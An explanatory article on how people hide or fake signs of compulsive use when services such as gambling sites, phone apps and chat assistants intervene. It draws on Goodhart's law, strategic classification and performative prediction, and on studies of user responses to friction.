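# How users hide or fake signs of compulsive use once a system acts on them

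## What compulsion signals are and why people respond to them

Some online services watch for signs that a customer is using them compulsively, and intervene when they detect them. A gambling site sends a warning or caps deposits, a phone closes an app for the night, and a chat assistant suggests a break. OpenAI routes some ChatGPT conversations that contain signs of distress to a more cautious model. People who encounter these measures learn what triggers them, and some then change what the service can observe while continuing the habit.

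Suppose a man talks to an assistant every night until three in the morning, and has twice written that he means to stop at midnight. One night he sees a reminder that he has been chatting for a long time and might want a break. The next week, activity on his account stops at half past twelve, and when the assistant asks about the late conversations, he writes that they are the best part of his day. He may have started sleeping, or he may now talk until three somewhere else. He may mean what he wrote, or he may have guessed that writing it would keep the reminders away. The company can't tell from its log which of these is true.

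The late hours and the broken resolutions are compulsion signals, observable patterns that a service takes as evidence that a person is acting against what he would want on reflection. The reminder is friction, which is anything a system adds to make an action slower, harder or less attractive, from a pop-up to an outright block. The company would like to know whether the man endorses his own desire or behaviour, meaning that he approves of it on reflection.

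That notion comes mostly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving did not move him; if he gives in to it anyway, he acts against his own will. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) calls people wholehearted when they have no such conflict. A wholehearted user, then, uses a service heavily and endorses doing so, while a compelled user's use goes against what they would want on reflection.

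### Why the evidence is indirect

No service can observe endorsement. It observes behaviour and statements, and each of the usual signals has a second reading.

Among the signs of compulsive use, failed attempts to stop come closest to compulsion itself, because a person who tries to quit apparently doesn't want the habit. But people also try to quit because a spouse asked them to, or they quit for two weeks and find that they preferred life before. Repeated changes to a limit may mean that the person gives in every evening, or that they guessed badly at a sensible limit and are still adjusting it. Chasing losses, which means betting more to win back money already lost, can come from an urge that the gambler hates or from a mistaken belief about the odds that he holds calmly. Regret is also ambiguous, because a gambler who regrets Saturday's losses may regret losing the money but not having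 gambled.

A more serious problem is that most of these signals track loss of control, which is not the same as lack of endorsement. Pomona College course notes on Frankfurt's 1971 paper describe his examples of an unwilling addict, who takes the drug and wishes he did not want it, and a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would crave the drug whatever he thought about it. A log of doses would look the same for both. According to *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), both addicts lack control over what they do, but they differ in whether the act expresses the self.

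Clinical definitions do not separate willing addicts from unwilling ones, because clinicians wrote them for another purpose. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) defines behavioural addictions by persistent engagement despite adverse consequences, together with diminished control. This definition leaves out whether people endorse their own behaviour, so a detector built on it will flag some willing addicts along with the unwilling ones. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the detector is for. A regulator who wants to prevent financial ruin, for example, may not much care whether customers endorsed the behaviour that ruined them.

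Some philosophers doubt that outsiders can make the distinction. According to the summary in the University at Buffalo's *Savulescu and Foddy*, Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend a "liberal" account of addiction, in which addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites and we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. When a man asks a friend to take away his bank card, that seems to be decent evidence against this view in his own case. The view has more force against a detector that has only time stamps and deposits.

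### How British gambling operators look for harm

Online gambling has the most developed detectors in everyday use. Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, makes monitoring a condition of nearly every online licence. Its *Remote customer interaction* provision requires operators to monitor each account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator: spend, patterns of spend, time spent, gambling behaviour, contact from the customer, use of gambling management tools, and account details. The industry calls these markers of harm. The Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022) gives examples of each.

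| Kind of indicator | Examples |
|---|---|
| Spend, its pattern, and time | Bursts of deposits, large sums on payday, lengthening sessions, overnight play |
| Gambling behaviour | Chasing losses, erratic betting, high stakes after a big win |
| Contact from the customer | Anger, frequent complaints about not winning, requests for bonuses after a loss |
| Use of management tools | Changed deposit limits, repeated time-outs, earlier self-exclusion (a voluntary, time-bound ban that gamblers place on themselves), limits too high to mean anything |
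| Account details | Failed deposits, several payment methods, winnings never withdrawn, evasiveness when the operator asks for information |

Two of those entries, evasiveness and setting a limit for show, concern how the customer reacts to being watched. The Commission in effect treats some responses to friction as signals.

When a customer is flagged, the operator must respond in proportion to the number and strength of the indicators. The mildest responses are a pop-up or email about spending tools, or information about the customer's own play. The next steps are phoning the customer and directing them to outside help, then requiring them to set a spending limit. After that, the operator stops direct marketing and bonus offers, and imposes its own limit or time-out. The last resort is to close the account. Operators need not follow this order, and a serious flag just after registration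 calls for a serious response immediately. When indicators are strong, the first action must be automatic, but a staff member must then review it for each customer, and the customer may contest it.

The rule also requires operators to check that they contact customers at least as often as published rates of problem gambling would predict. It sets no maximum, so a cautious compliance department has more reason to flag too many people than too few.

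According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), the biggest online operators recorded 5.2 million customer interactions between January and March 2026, 32 per cent more than a year earlier. Most were automated, and direct interactions fell by 9 per cent. The total counts contacts rather than customers, since one customer can receive several in a quarter. The Commission attributes a higher number of automated interactions to several operators refining their algorithms during the year, so the rise does not prove that gambling got worse. The series, which the Commission began during the pandemic, ends with this quarter. Grewal (2026) explains in *Closing the chapter on COVID* that operators' quarterly returns now overlap with it.

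Detectors can also fail when the customer hides nothing. The Gambling Commission's *Petfre (Gibraltar) Limited Public Statement* (2026) describes how the company behind betfred.com, after flagging an account for a safer-gambling review, would not flag it again for seven days. One customer passed a deposit trigger and received an interaction, and the company decided to do nothing more. Within the next 24 hours the customer deposited and lost another £17,900. The company had no automated process for strong indicators and had not clearly defined what a strong indicator was. It paid £900,000 to settle. The Commission mentions no concealment in the case. Counts of evasion have to allow for missed flags like this one, where the behaviour was visible and the company was slow to act.

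### Why a flagged person reacts

People sometimes work against measures meant to help them, even measures they asked for. The economist Schelling (1982) offered a way to understand this in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*. He said that people often act as if two selves were alternately in command, though he declined to say whether two selves really exist. He was describing decisions about which a person's preferences at the time of action differ from the ones he held earlier, so that at noon he would choose to restrict what he can do at midnight: "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

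Schelling distinguished self-command problems from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who doesn't want dinner at breakfast time doesn't object to eating it at eight that evening. In Schelling's hotel example, a guest who expects to want the late movie normally makes sure that the room has a television. A guest with a self-command problem expects the same desire but asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra to have the set disconnected. The man with the assistant has this problem if at noon he would gladly have someone lock the service at midnight, but not if he merely doesn't feel like chatting at noon.

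In 1981 Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin formally modelled a person as a farsighted planner and a myopic doer. The doer cares only about present pleasure, while the planner tries to maximise the sum of the doer's pleasures over time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) presents the model as a theory of people who fail to carry out their best plan even when they can compute it. In a lecture published by Chicago Booth, Thaler traces the idea to a dinner where he took a bowl of cashews away from his guests. They thanked him, though they were economists whose theory implied that losing an option could not please them. Thaler and Shefrin treated the planner and doer like a boss and an employee. The planner can use commitment, which removes an option, or something resembling guilt, which leaves the option in place but makes it less enjoyable.

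Friction works in the same two ways, with blocks acting as commitment and reminders acting mostly as guilt, if they work at all. Thaler describes guilt as a tax on consumption that reduces the pleasure of each bite, so the doer gains by getting rid of the reminder even if he never meant to obey it. He also knows everything the planner knew, including what set the reminder off. Schelling (1978) observed in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* that the wayward self can spoil the other's plan by getting control only occasionally. In later lectures, Schelling remarked that even someone absorbed in a puzzle or a daydream can be "as sneaky as an addict" in getting back to it.

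The picture fits some kinds of friction better than others. When a gambler sets his own deposit limit, his planner is in effect asking the operator for help. In *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice*, Schelling lists "submit to surveillance" among the tactics people use on themselves. With markers of harm, by contrast, the operator watches whether or not any planner asked it to. A wholehearted user gets no benefit from the friction that follows, so he has a good reason to avoid it. Schelling also admitted a bias that matters to anyone who designs these systems. He said he wrote only when he was awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed went unrepresented.

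### Four motives behind the same record

If the man whose account now goes quiet at half past twelve has moved his late conversations elsewhere, at least four motives could explain the move and the cheerful statement.

A user who hides his late-night use may be hiding a compulsion. In that case, he knows he wants to stop but hides the use because at one in the morning he wants to carry on, or because he is ashamed.

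He may instead have talked himself into believing what he wrote because it was convenient. The company could then question him without catching him in a lie. Frankfurt remarks that people often pretend to be following reason or love when something else is going on. Yet his theory makes this case hard to judge, since he allows that a person can accept a desire as his own in "weary resignation" as well as with approval. A man who has stopped fighting his late nights and accepted them may have rationalised a compulsion, or he may now endorse the habit. There may not always be a fact of the matter about which he has done.

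People who don't use a system compulsively also get annoyed by false alarms. For a man who works late shifts, three in the morning is his evening. He will say whatever dismisses the reminder, and his answer will be true. Money thresholds cause the same annoyance. In a summary of research on gamblers' attitudes, the Gambling Commission describes a proposed check for financial vulnerability after a net loss of £125 within thirty days. The check was meant to find customers in serious difficulty, such as those under a bankruptcy order, but many people can lose £125 in a month and still pay the rent.

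The man may also want privacy. He may not want a company to record when he sleeps or what keeps him awake, and would object just as much if the record were flattering. Gamblers have similar worries about handing over documents. Some participants in the research behind the Gambling Commission's *Initial findings from new data on consumer trust* were concerned about the information they had to provide before they could withdraw their money, and the Commission's contact centre hears similar complaints. Under the guidance, unwillingness to provide information is itself a marker of harm, so a customer who guards his privacy can appear more likely to be experiencing harm.

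A person can have several of these motives at once and can move between them within a week. The company could tell them apart more easily if it knew the person's total use across every service, or what he would choose at noon with no reminder at stake, but it usually can't learn either.

Whatever the motive, people tend to react in one of three ways. Performed endorsement means stating or showing approval because doing so removes friction, and it can be sincere, as the shift worker's is. Splitting means spreading the activity over several accounts, devices or services so that each record looks moderate. Evading limits means getting past a block, or loosening it, after it takes effect. Performed endorsement makes the person's statements less reliable as evidence, and splitting reduces the activity the service can count. Evading a limit may leave the signal intact and defeat only the response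 to it. Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value once someone uses it as a target or trigger, applies most directly to the statements and the counts.

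## How a signal loses its value once it triggers friction

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once someone relies on it "for control purposes". Signs of compulsive use are patterns of this kind. Suppose people who chat past two in the morning are more likely to have tried and failed to cut down. If a company starts sending reminders at two, late hours may soon become poor evidence of compulsive use.

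*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a signal can lose its value, and only one of them involves people working against the measure.

### Four ways a measure fails

The simplest kind of failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, comes from noise. They model the measure as the true goal plus a random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects for large errors. This happens with any inexact measure, however carefully chosen. If a company flags the one per cent of accounts with the most night-time hours, it will catch some highly compulsive users, but also shift workers and couples who share a login.

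Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Suppose a company builds its detector from people who use an assistant for one to five hours a day, and finds that those who use it longer abandon more of their limits. An account active for twenty hours a day is probably shared by several people or run by software, rather than used by one person four times as compelled as a five-hour user. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the harm depends on how often very large gaps between measure and goal occur. If such gaps are common enough, pushing harder on the measure can damage the goal; otherwise, it only stops helping.

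In the causal kind, the company's own action breaks the link between the signal and compulsive use. If it locks every user's app at midnight, recorded use after midnight falls to zero for everyone, so late-night use no longer distinguishes compulsive users from others. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning and makes the grades useless as a measure of it.

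The adversarial kind requires other people with their own aims. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Friction fits this version well, because nobody had a reason to care which account recorded their hours until the company started the reminders. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the person changes a cause of the measure that the regulator had ignored because it used to be constant. The number of accounts per person is such a cause. The company can ignore it while nearly everyone has one account, because hours per account then equal hours per person.

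A company whose detector gets worse after launch can't conclude from that alone that its users are hiding signs of compulsive use. Noise, unusual extreme cases and a midnight lock would each make the detector worse even if no user reacted to it.

### When hiding is worth the trouble

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects change their observable features, through effort or expense, to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard model and opens with the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Books are fairly cheap, so parents who know the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

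The model is a game with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury moves first and publishes a rule *f*. Contestant has features *x* and may change them to *x′*, paying a cost *c(x, x′)*. Jury then applies the rule to *x′*, but scores a success only if the verdict is right about the original *x*. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, use a version in which Contestant tries to maximise

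*f(x′) − c(x, x′)*,

where *f* is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise. A person who faces an unfavourable verdict will change features whenever the cheapest sufficient change costs less than 1.

In a compulsion detector, *x* could be hours of use a night, and the favourable verdict is to be left alone. Suppose the company applies friction to anyone who exceeds 3 hours. The annoyance and lost time amount to a loss of 1 unit for the user, and hiding an hour of use amounts to a loss of 0.5. A user with *x* hours has to hide *x* − 3 hours to avoid the friction, for a loss of 0.5(*x* − 3), which is less than 1 when *x* is below 5. The loss from hiding is 0.25 at 3.5 hours and 0.75 at 4.5 hours, so users at both levels are better off hiding. At 6 hours it would be 1.5, so that user puts up with the friction.

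Everyone between 3 and 5 hours therefore shows up in the log at exactly 3. This creates a spike at 3 and a gap above it, but the heaviest users still appear where they did before. A company that worries mainly about the worst cases could accept this.

The detector stops working if users can hide any amount of use for one fixed cost, as they might by opening a second account. Suppose that cost is 0.8 and avoiding the friction is worth 1. Every user above the trigger then gains 0.2 by hiding, whether their use is three and a half hours or ten, so the detector flags nobody. Moving the trigger doesn't help, because a person who can hide one hour can hide nine for the same cost.

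How the signal decays as friction gets harsher also depends on whether the burden of hiding grows with the hours hidden or is fixed. If the burden is 0.5 per hour hidden, users with up to 4.4 hours of use hide when friction is 0.7, and those with up to 4.8 hours hide when it is 0.9. If the burden is fixed at 0.8, nobody hides at 0.7 and everybody hides at 0.9. A company that tests a mild reminder, sees little evasion and then replaces it with a block could lose the whole signal in one step.

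If each hour takes effort to hide, the company can allow for hiding when it sets the trigger. Suppose it wants to flag people who exceed 3 hours, and users will hide up to two hours to avoid the friction. It should then set the trigger at 1, so that everyone below 3 hours can stay under it and everyone above 3 remains visible. Hardt and colleagues prove that an algorithm can efficiently find nearly the best rule for separable costs. Roughly, this means that each state has its own cost and a person who moves between states bears the difference, as with hidden hours. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the earlier result that finding the best rule is intractable without restrictions on the costs. Even in the easy case, people who use the service for two hours a night now have to hide an hour to avoid the friction. Milli and colleagues call the expected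 cost to such people the social burden.

This model assumes that every change in a user's features is a trick. But a user who actually goes to bed after three hours also gives up some enjoyment, perhaps also worth 0.5 an hour, and is counted in the same spike as a user who carries on elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues judge the rule by what people were like before they reacted, which makes sense when the reaction is buying books and leaving them unread. A company that sends reminders hopes that people will react, so part of the spike may be a sign that the reminders are working.

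The other assumption is that users know the rule, which companies seldom publish in full. Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy protects a rule for long, since rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the system's decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models users who estimate an unpublished rule from the data they can see. In *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026), Lv, Zheng and colleagues model people who start with several candidate rules and revise their beliefs after each response from the system. They prove that these beliefs converge on the rule in force. Their subject is fairness constraints in decisions such as hiring, so the result applies to nightly reminders only by analogy. They also prove that under full secrecy, people waste effort on changes that don't matter and fewer of those who qualify get accepted. A pop-up that appears at the same point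 every night gives users about the most informative feedback possible. Someone whose account a staff member reviews once a month would take much longer to find the trigger.

### Who hides

Users differ in the burdens they face, although the discussion so far has treated those burdens as equal. The value of the remaining signal depends on which users evade.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are compelled and 900 wholehearted. The sign that triggers friction appears in 80 of the compelled users and 90 of the wholehearted ones. The service therefore flags 170 people, and its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 80 out of 170, or 47 per cent. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears among compelled users than among wholehearted ones, is 80 per cent divided by 10 per cent, or 8.

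Then people learn what the sign is, and some of those whom the service would have flagged stop showing it.

| Who evades | Compelled users still flagged | Wholehearted users still flagged | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80 | 90 | 47% | 8 |
| 60% of compelled, 20% of wholehearted | 32 | 72 | 31% | 4 |
| 40% of each | 48 | 54 | 47% | 8 |
| 20% of compelled, 60% of wholehearted | 64 | 36 | 64% | 16 |

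A flag becomes weaker evidence of compulsion if compelled users evade more than wholehearted users do. It becomes stronger if wholehearted users evade more, because compelled users then make up a larger share of those still flagged. Equal evasion leaves the strength of the evidence unchanged. Evasion multiplies the likelihood ratio by the share of flagged compelled users who stay visible, divided by the same share for wholehearted users. In the second row, that is 0.4 divided by 0.8, which halves the ratio.

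The service finds fewer compelled users in every case. A company can easily miss this because the accounts it flagged are much easier to check than the ones it didn't. In the last row, a team that audits its flags would report that precision had risen from 47 to 64 per cent, while the service now missed 16 compelled users it used to find. The lack of a flag also becomes weaker evidence that a user is not compelled. Before anyone evades, 2.4 per cent of unflagged users are compelled. This rises to 7.6 per cent when compelled users evade more, and to 4 per cent even when wholehearted users evade more.

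Researchers have tended to make assumptions about who evades. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that only people with something to hide change their features, as spammers do and honest senders of email mostly don't. That seems a poor fit here, since wholehearted users dislike pointless friction too. If only compelled users evaded, precision would be at its worst. The paper is more useful for its assumptions that hiding is harder for some people than for others, and that the company can see neither how hard it is for each person nor how anyone originally behaved. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models whole groups that differ in how hard they find the same change. A person with a spare phone and some technical skill can hide more easily than one without, whether or not either is compelled.

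### Muddled information

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this last point. Each person has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can change what observers see. An observer sees one number that mixes the two. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, the number carries more information about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

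Suppose Ana naturally spends 5 hours a night on a service and Ben spends 4. Ana is good at hiding her use, and Ben can't hide his at all. Each user's recorded hours equal natural hours minus ability times stakes, where ability is 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and stakes measure how much depends on the log. (In Frankel and Kartik's model, people push their numbers up to get a better result, so the sign here is reversed.) When nothing depends on the log, Ana has 5 recorded hours and Ben has 4. At stakes of 0.5, both have 4. At stakes of 1, Ana has 3 and Ben has 4, so the company sends its strongest warning to Ben, the lighter user.

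Gaming a signal does not always destroy the information in it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a companion paper by Frankel and Kartik (2019), describes a classic case from the economist Michael Spence in which the people who deserve the better result also find it easier to produce the signal. The observer can then tell exactly who deserves it. For compulsion, this would require wholehearted users to find it reliably easier than compelled ones to reduce their recorded hours. That is conceivable, since a person who can take or leave the habit can stop early on nights when it matters. But the log is muddled by spare phones and technical skill, which wholehearted users are not reliably more likely to have.

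The companion paper also examines how heavily a decision-maker should rely on data that people can game. A naive company looks at behaviour from before launch, finds that each unit of the signal predicts one unit of the trait, and gives the signal a weight of 1. People respond, the relationship weakens, and the company re-estimates the weight until it fits the data produced under it, which happens at 0.7 in Frankel and Kartik's illustration. They prove that the company would make more accurate decisions with a lower weight, say 0.6, because people would game less and the data would improve. But the better data would justify a weight of 0.75, so the company must keep using 0.6 even though its own analysts could show that this is too low for the data. The argument assumes that the company cares only about accuracy and that gaming has no value in itself.

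*Muddled Information* shows that revealing people's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to those who could already see them. If a betting operator shared its markers of harm with mortgage lenders, for example, customers would have a second reason to keep their records clean, and the operator's own detector would probably become less accurate.

### Retraining on the disguise

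Developers usually fix an outdated detector by retraining it on recent data, but recent data on compulsion signals come from people who have already reacted to the old detector.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives this problem a general form, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative when acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. In the paper's framework, each model has its own data distribution, the one that appears after deployment, whereas ordinary machine learning assumes a single fixed distribution. Retraining means finding the best model for the data that resulted from deploying the previous one, deploying it, and repeating. If this process settles, it settles on a performatively stable model, which is the best available for the data that results from its own deployment.

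The effect of retraining a compulsion detector depends on where the company gets its labels, the records of which users really were compelled. Many companies would review only the flagged accounts and label the rest healthy. In the second row of the table, 48 compelled users have learned to keep their record just under the trigger, so such a company would label them healthy too. A detector retrained on those labels will treat the pattern of use these 48 people share as a sign of health.

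Accurate labels help only partly. In the earlier case where hiding carries a burden of 0.5 an hour, assume that true hours are spread evenly and that the company eventually learns who really exceeded 3. After the first round, nearly everyone in the spike at 3 hours turns out to be above 3, so the retrained rule flags the spike by setting the trigger slightly lower. Users then lower the hours they show to stay under it. This repeats until the trigger reaches 2 hours, where the spike contains people whose true use runs from 2 to 4 hours, half of them over 3. With any lower trigger, most people in the spike would be under 3, and flagging them would reduce accuracy, so retraining stops. Everyone between 3 and 4 hours is still hidden. A trigger of 1 hour would have exposed them all, as shown earlier, but the company can't learn this from the data at 2 hours.

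*Performative Prediction*, a 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, compares stable models to echo chambers because the data a company sees at a stable point do not refute its model, even when a much better one exists.

Retraining may also never settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if a small change in the model produces a small enough change in behaviour. If any one of these conditions is missing, it can fail to converge. The last condition seems to be violated here because hiding takes a fixed amount of effort, so raising friction from just below 0.8 to just above it makes every flagged user hide at once.

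The problem is worse when users arrive one at a time and each reacts to the current rule. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) studies a textbook method that keeps a list of candidate rules, follows the majority, and crosses out every rule that proves wrong. If one candidate is perfect and nobody games the system, the method makes few mistakes because each one removes at least half the list, but when people do game it, the method can keep making mistakes forever. The paper also notes that the learner in this setting has no useful supply of unmanipulated data.

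*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) offers a more hopeful result on one part of the problem. Hardt assumes that the outcome depends partly on the model's predictions and partly on a "stable signal" that the model doesn't affect. He shows that retraining can recover the direction of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much larger, provided that the company shrinks its predictions at each step (regularisation). Suppose the average outcome equals the stable signal plus twice the current prediction. With plain retraining, the predictions keep growing, because each round doubles the last prediction and adds the stable signal. If the company divides the result by 5 at each step, the predictions settle at one third of the stable signal, which is too small but still ranks people in the right order.

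This would help a company whose warnings change how much people use the service, but it helps much less when users disguise their use. Hardt allows the model to make any change to how often each pattern of behaviour appears, as long as the relationship between each pattern and the stable part of the outcome stays the same. When a five-hour user starts to look like a three-hour user, a record of three hours no longer means what it did, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

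### Evidence from a music player

These models all assume that people adjust their behaviour to what they think a system measures. The best direct test of this assumption did not involve compulsive use. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people to use it, keeping 657 after excluding participants for technical faults, failed attention checks and extreme values. Each participant listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what participants did, so any difference in behaviour had to come from their beliefs.

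The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general public. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, another that it would give more weight to listening time, and a third nothing about how it worked.

Participants who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. That is about 1.8 times as many, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9. The listening-time group also averaged about three fewer likes and dislikes than the group told nothing, even though its instructions never mentioned those buttons. Cen and colleagues conclude that people arrive with a theory of how such systems work and already behave accordingly.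 If so, even the data a company collects before launching a detector may not show users' natural behaviour.

Participants who were promised personal recommendations also gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song, as if they were training the system instead of listening. This result is more convincing because the promise included no hint about which buttons to press. But if people were adjusting their behaviour to get better recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those promised them, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did.

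Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants ever tried to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in ordinary life. About 47 per cent described doing so, 28 per cent did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are uncertain because the question was leading and the researchers had ChatGPT sort the replies in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47 per cent figure. Some people pressed "like" on songs they disliked in order to hear more of the genre, others used private browsing or kept extra accounts, and one tried to be "purposefully unpredictable".

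The experiment supports the premise that people who learn what a system measures will change their behaviour, even when only a few song suggestions are at stake. It can't show how compelled users behave, because the researchers didn't measure compulsion and the player imposed no friction. Many participants wanted the system to learn their preferences better, whereas a person who evades a limit usually wants it to learn less about them. Pressing a button also takes far less effort than hiding two hours of use a night. And because the results are averages over groups, Cen and colleagues could not tell how many participants had adapted. The evasion rates that determine whether a flag gains or loses value, such as the 60 and 20 per cent in the table, have to come from services where people have a reason to hide their use.

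## Performed endorsement: saying what removes the friction

Telling a service that a late night was well spent takes almost no effort, so people's answers about their use are likely to change before their behaviour does.

A service detects a pattern, such as a third late night in a row, and prompts the user to say whether this is what they want. After a few prompts, users learn that "no" brings a warning or a delay and "yes" returns them to what they were doing. They can start answering "yes" without deciding to deceive anyone, because people tend to repeat an answer that makes an annoying box disappear, much as they learn to close cookie notices without reading them.

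In terms of the strategic classification model, changing an answer costs almost nothing, so even the heaviest users can give the favourable one.

### What a free statement can reveal

Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no money or effort to send, commits the sender to nothing, and makes a claim the listener can't check. The standard analysis, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), works out when a better-informed sender will tell a listener anything useful.

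If saying "I mean it" lowered the company's estimate that a user was compelled, and so removed the friction, both compelled and wholehearted users who wanted the friction gone would say it. The company would then have no reason to treat the statement as evidence. In the earlier example, the service flagged 170 people, of whom 80 were compelled. If all 170 say they endorse their use, 47 per cent of those who say so are compelled, the same share as before the company asked.

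The answer carries some information if some compelled users want help. Suppose 16 of the 80 admit that they would like to stop, and no wholehearted user says this. Of the 154 people who still endorse their use, 64 are compelled, or 42 per cent. An endorsement therefore lowers the company's estimate of the chance that a user is compelled by only five percentage points, whereas an admission makes it certain. Many people also dislike lying, which probably makes real answers a little more informative than they would be in the pure theory.

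Crawford and Sobel's main result concerns people whose aims partly agree with the listener's. Suppose that each user's need for friction lies between 0 and 1, with all levels equally likely, and that only the user knows it. The company wants to match the need exactly, while every user wants 0.1 less than they need. Precise answers can't be trusted, because someone who needs 0.6 would say 0.5. A vague answer can still be reliable. If users who need more than 0.7 say "I could use help" and everyone else says "I'm fine", the company sets friction at each group's average need, 0.85 or 0.35. A user who needs 0.7 would like 0.6, halfway between the two, and so has no preference. Users who need more than 0.7 do better by asking for help, and those who need less do better by saying "I'm fine".

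Even in this cooperative case, 70 per cent of users answer "I'm fine". If users wanted at least 0.25 less friction than the company did, the company would learn nothing from their answers. A service will therefore learn more from its questions if users expect it to respond roughly as they would like.

### A phone app that asked for a reason

*MindShift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a research app designed to interrupt only mindless use. In a preliminary study, people resented interruptions when they were using their phones for a task or deliberately resting after hard work. No reliable automatic method could distinguish these uses from mindless ones, so the app prompted users to report which kind it was.

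Each participant made a list of distracting apps. When they first opened one of these after unlocking the phone, they chose between "Habitual use", "Instrumental use" and "Relaxation", or quit. "Instrumental use" and "Relaxation" led straight to the distracting app, and only "Habitual use" led to friction. The study's app then asked two questions about the person's activity and mood, and a language model wrote a message urging them to stop. New messages followed every two minutes until the person left or the study's app had tried each suitable style of persuasion.

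Twenty-five people completed the five-week trial. In the first week they saw only the question about their reason. They then used the full version for two weeks and a simplified version that didn't account for mood for two weeks, in varying order.

| Change from the first week | Full version | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Openings labelled habitual | −77% | −81% |
| Time in those openings | −80% | −84% |
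| All openings of listed apps | −12% | −14% |
| All time in listed apps | −10% | −2% |

The use that participants called habitual almost disappeared, but their total use fell only slightly, and the fall in total openings was not statistically significant. Wu and colleagues describe this as a reduction in habitual use, but in their main results they do not test whether participants had started labelling the same openings differently.

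The published counts suggest that many openings did change label. Over the five weeks, participants called 7,539 of 54,467 openings habitual, or about 14 per cent. The number of habitual labels was about four fifths lower in the last four weeks than in the first, so the first week's share was probably around 30 per cent. That drop would remove about 24 of every 100 openings, but total openings fell by only 12 to 14 per 100, so openings under the other labels must have risen by about ten per 100. This estimate is rough, because the published percentages may be averages over participants. It also does not show that anyone lied, since people may have started to use their phones more deliberately, as the researchers hoped.

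Relabelling would also distort the app's main measure of success, the share of openings in which people accepted the advice and quit. That share rose from 12.7 per cent in the first week to 45.1 per cent with the full version, but the calculation left out openings labelled instrumental or relaxation. Suppose that 100 habitual openings lead to 13 exits, and that participants then relabel 60 of the other 87 as relaxation. The acceptance rate rises to 32.5 per cent (13 of 40), although the number of exits is the same.

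These participants had volunteered because they wanted to use their phones less, and they could dismiss every message. Customers who never asked for the friction would have more reason to choose whichever label removes it.

Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, later asked a similar question when the answer had no consequences. They interrupted 37 phone users up to 16 times a day for at least two weeks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they should stop or continue. The 5,772 answers had almost no relation to how long people then kept using the phone (a correlation of 0.07). People continued for more than five minutes in 53 per cent of cases when they leaned towards stopping, and in 51 per cent when they leaned towards continuing.

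One reason is that "continue" often meant "let me finish this", which might take ninety seconds, so even an honest answer is a poor forecast. But Zheng and Choe are mainly interested in the cases where people say they should stop and then don't, which made up about 15 per cent of answers. These cases are close to compulsion as the term is used in this subject, and a service can detect them only while people are willing to say "stop". If saying "stop" started to trigger a block, many people would presumably say "continue" instead, and these cases would disappear from the data. Zheng and Choe plan to collect answers first and train a model to predict them, so that a later tool doesn't have to keep asking.

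Another approach is to compare what people say with what they do. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention*, built an assistant that prompts computer users to state what they intend to do, with up to two clarifying questions. It then checks the screen every two seconds and sends a gentle notification if the activity doesn't match that intention. In a three-week trial with 22 people, a language model classified them as off task 10 per cent of the time with the assistant and 17 per cent with a simple reminder.

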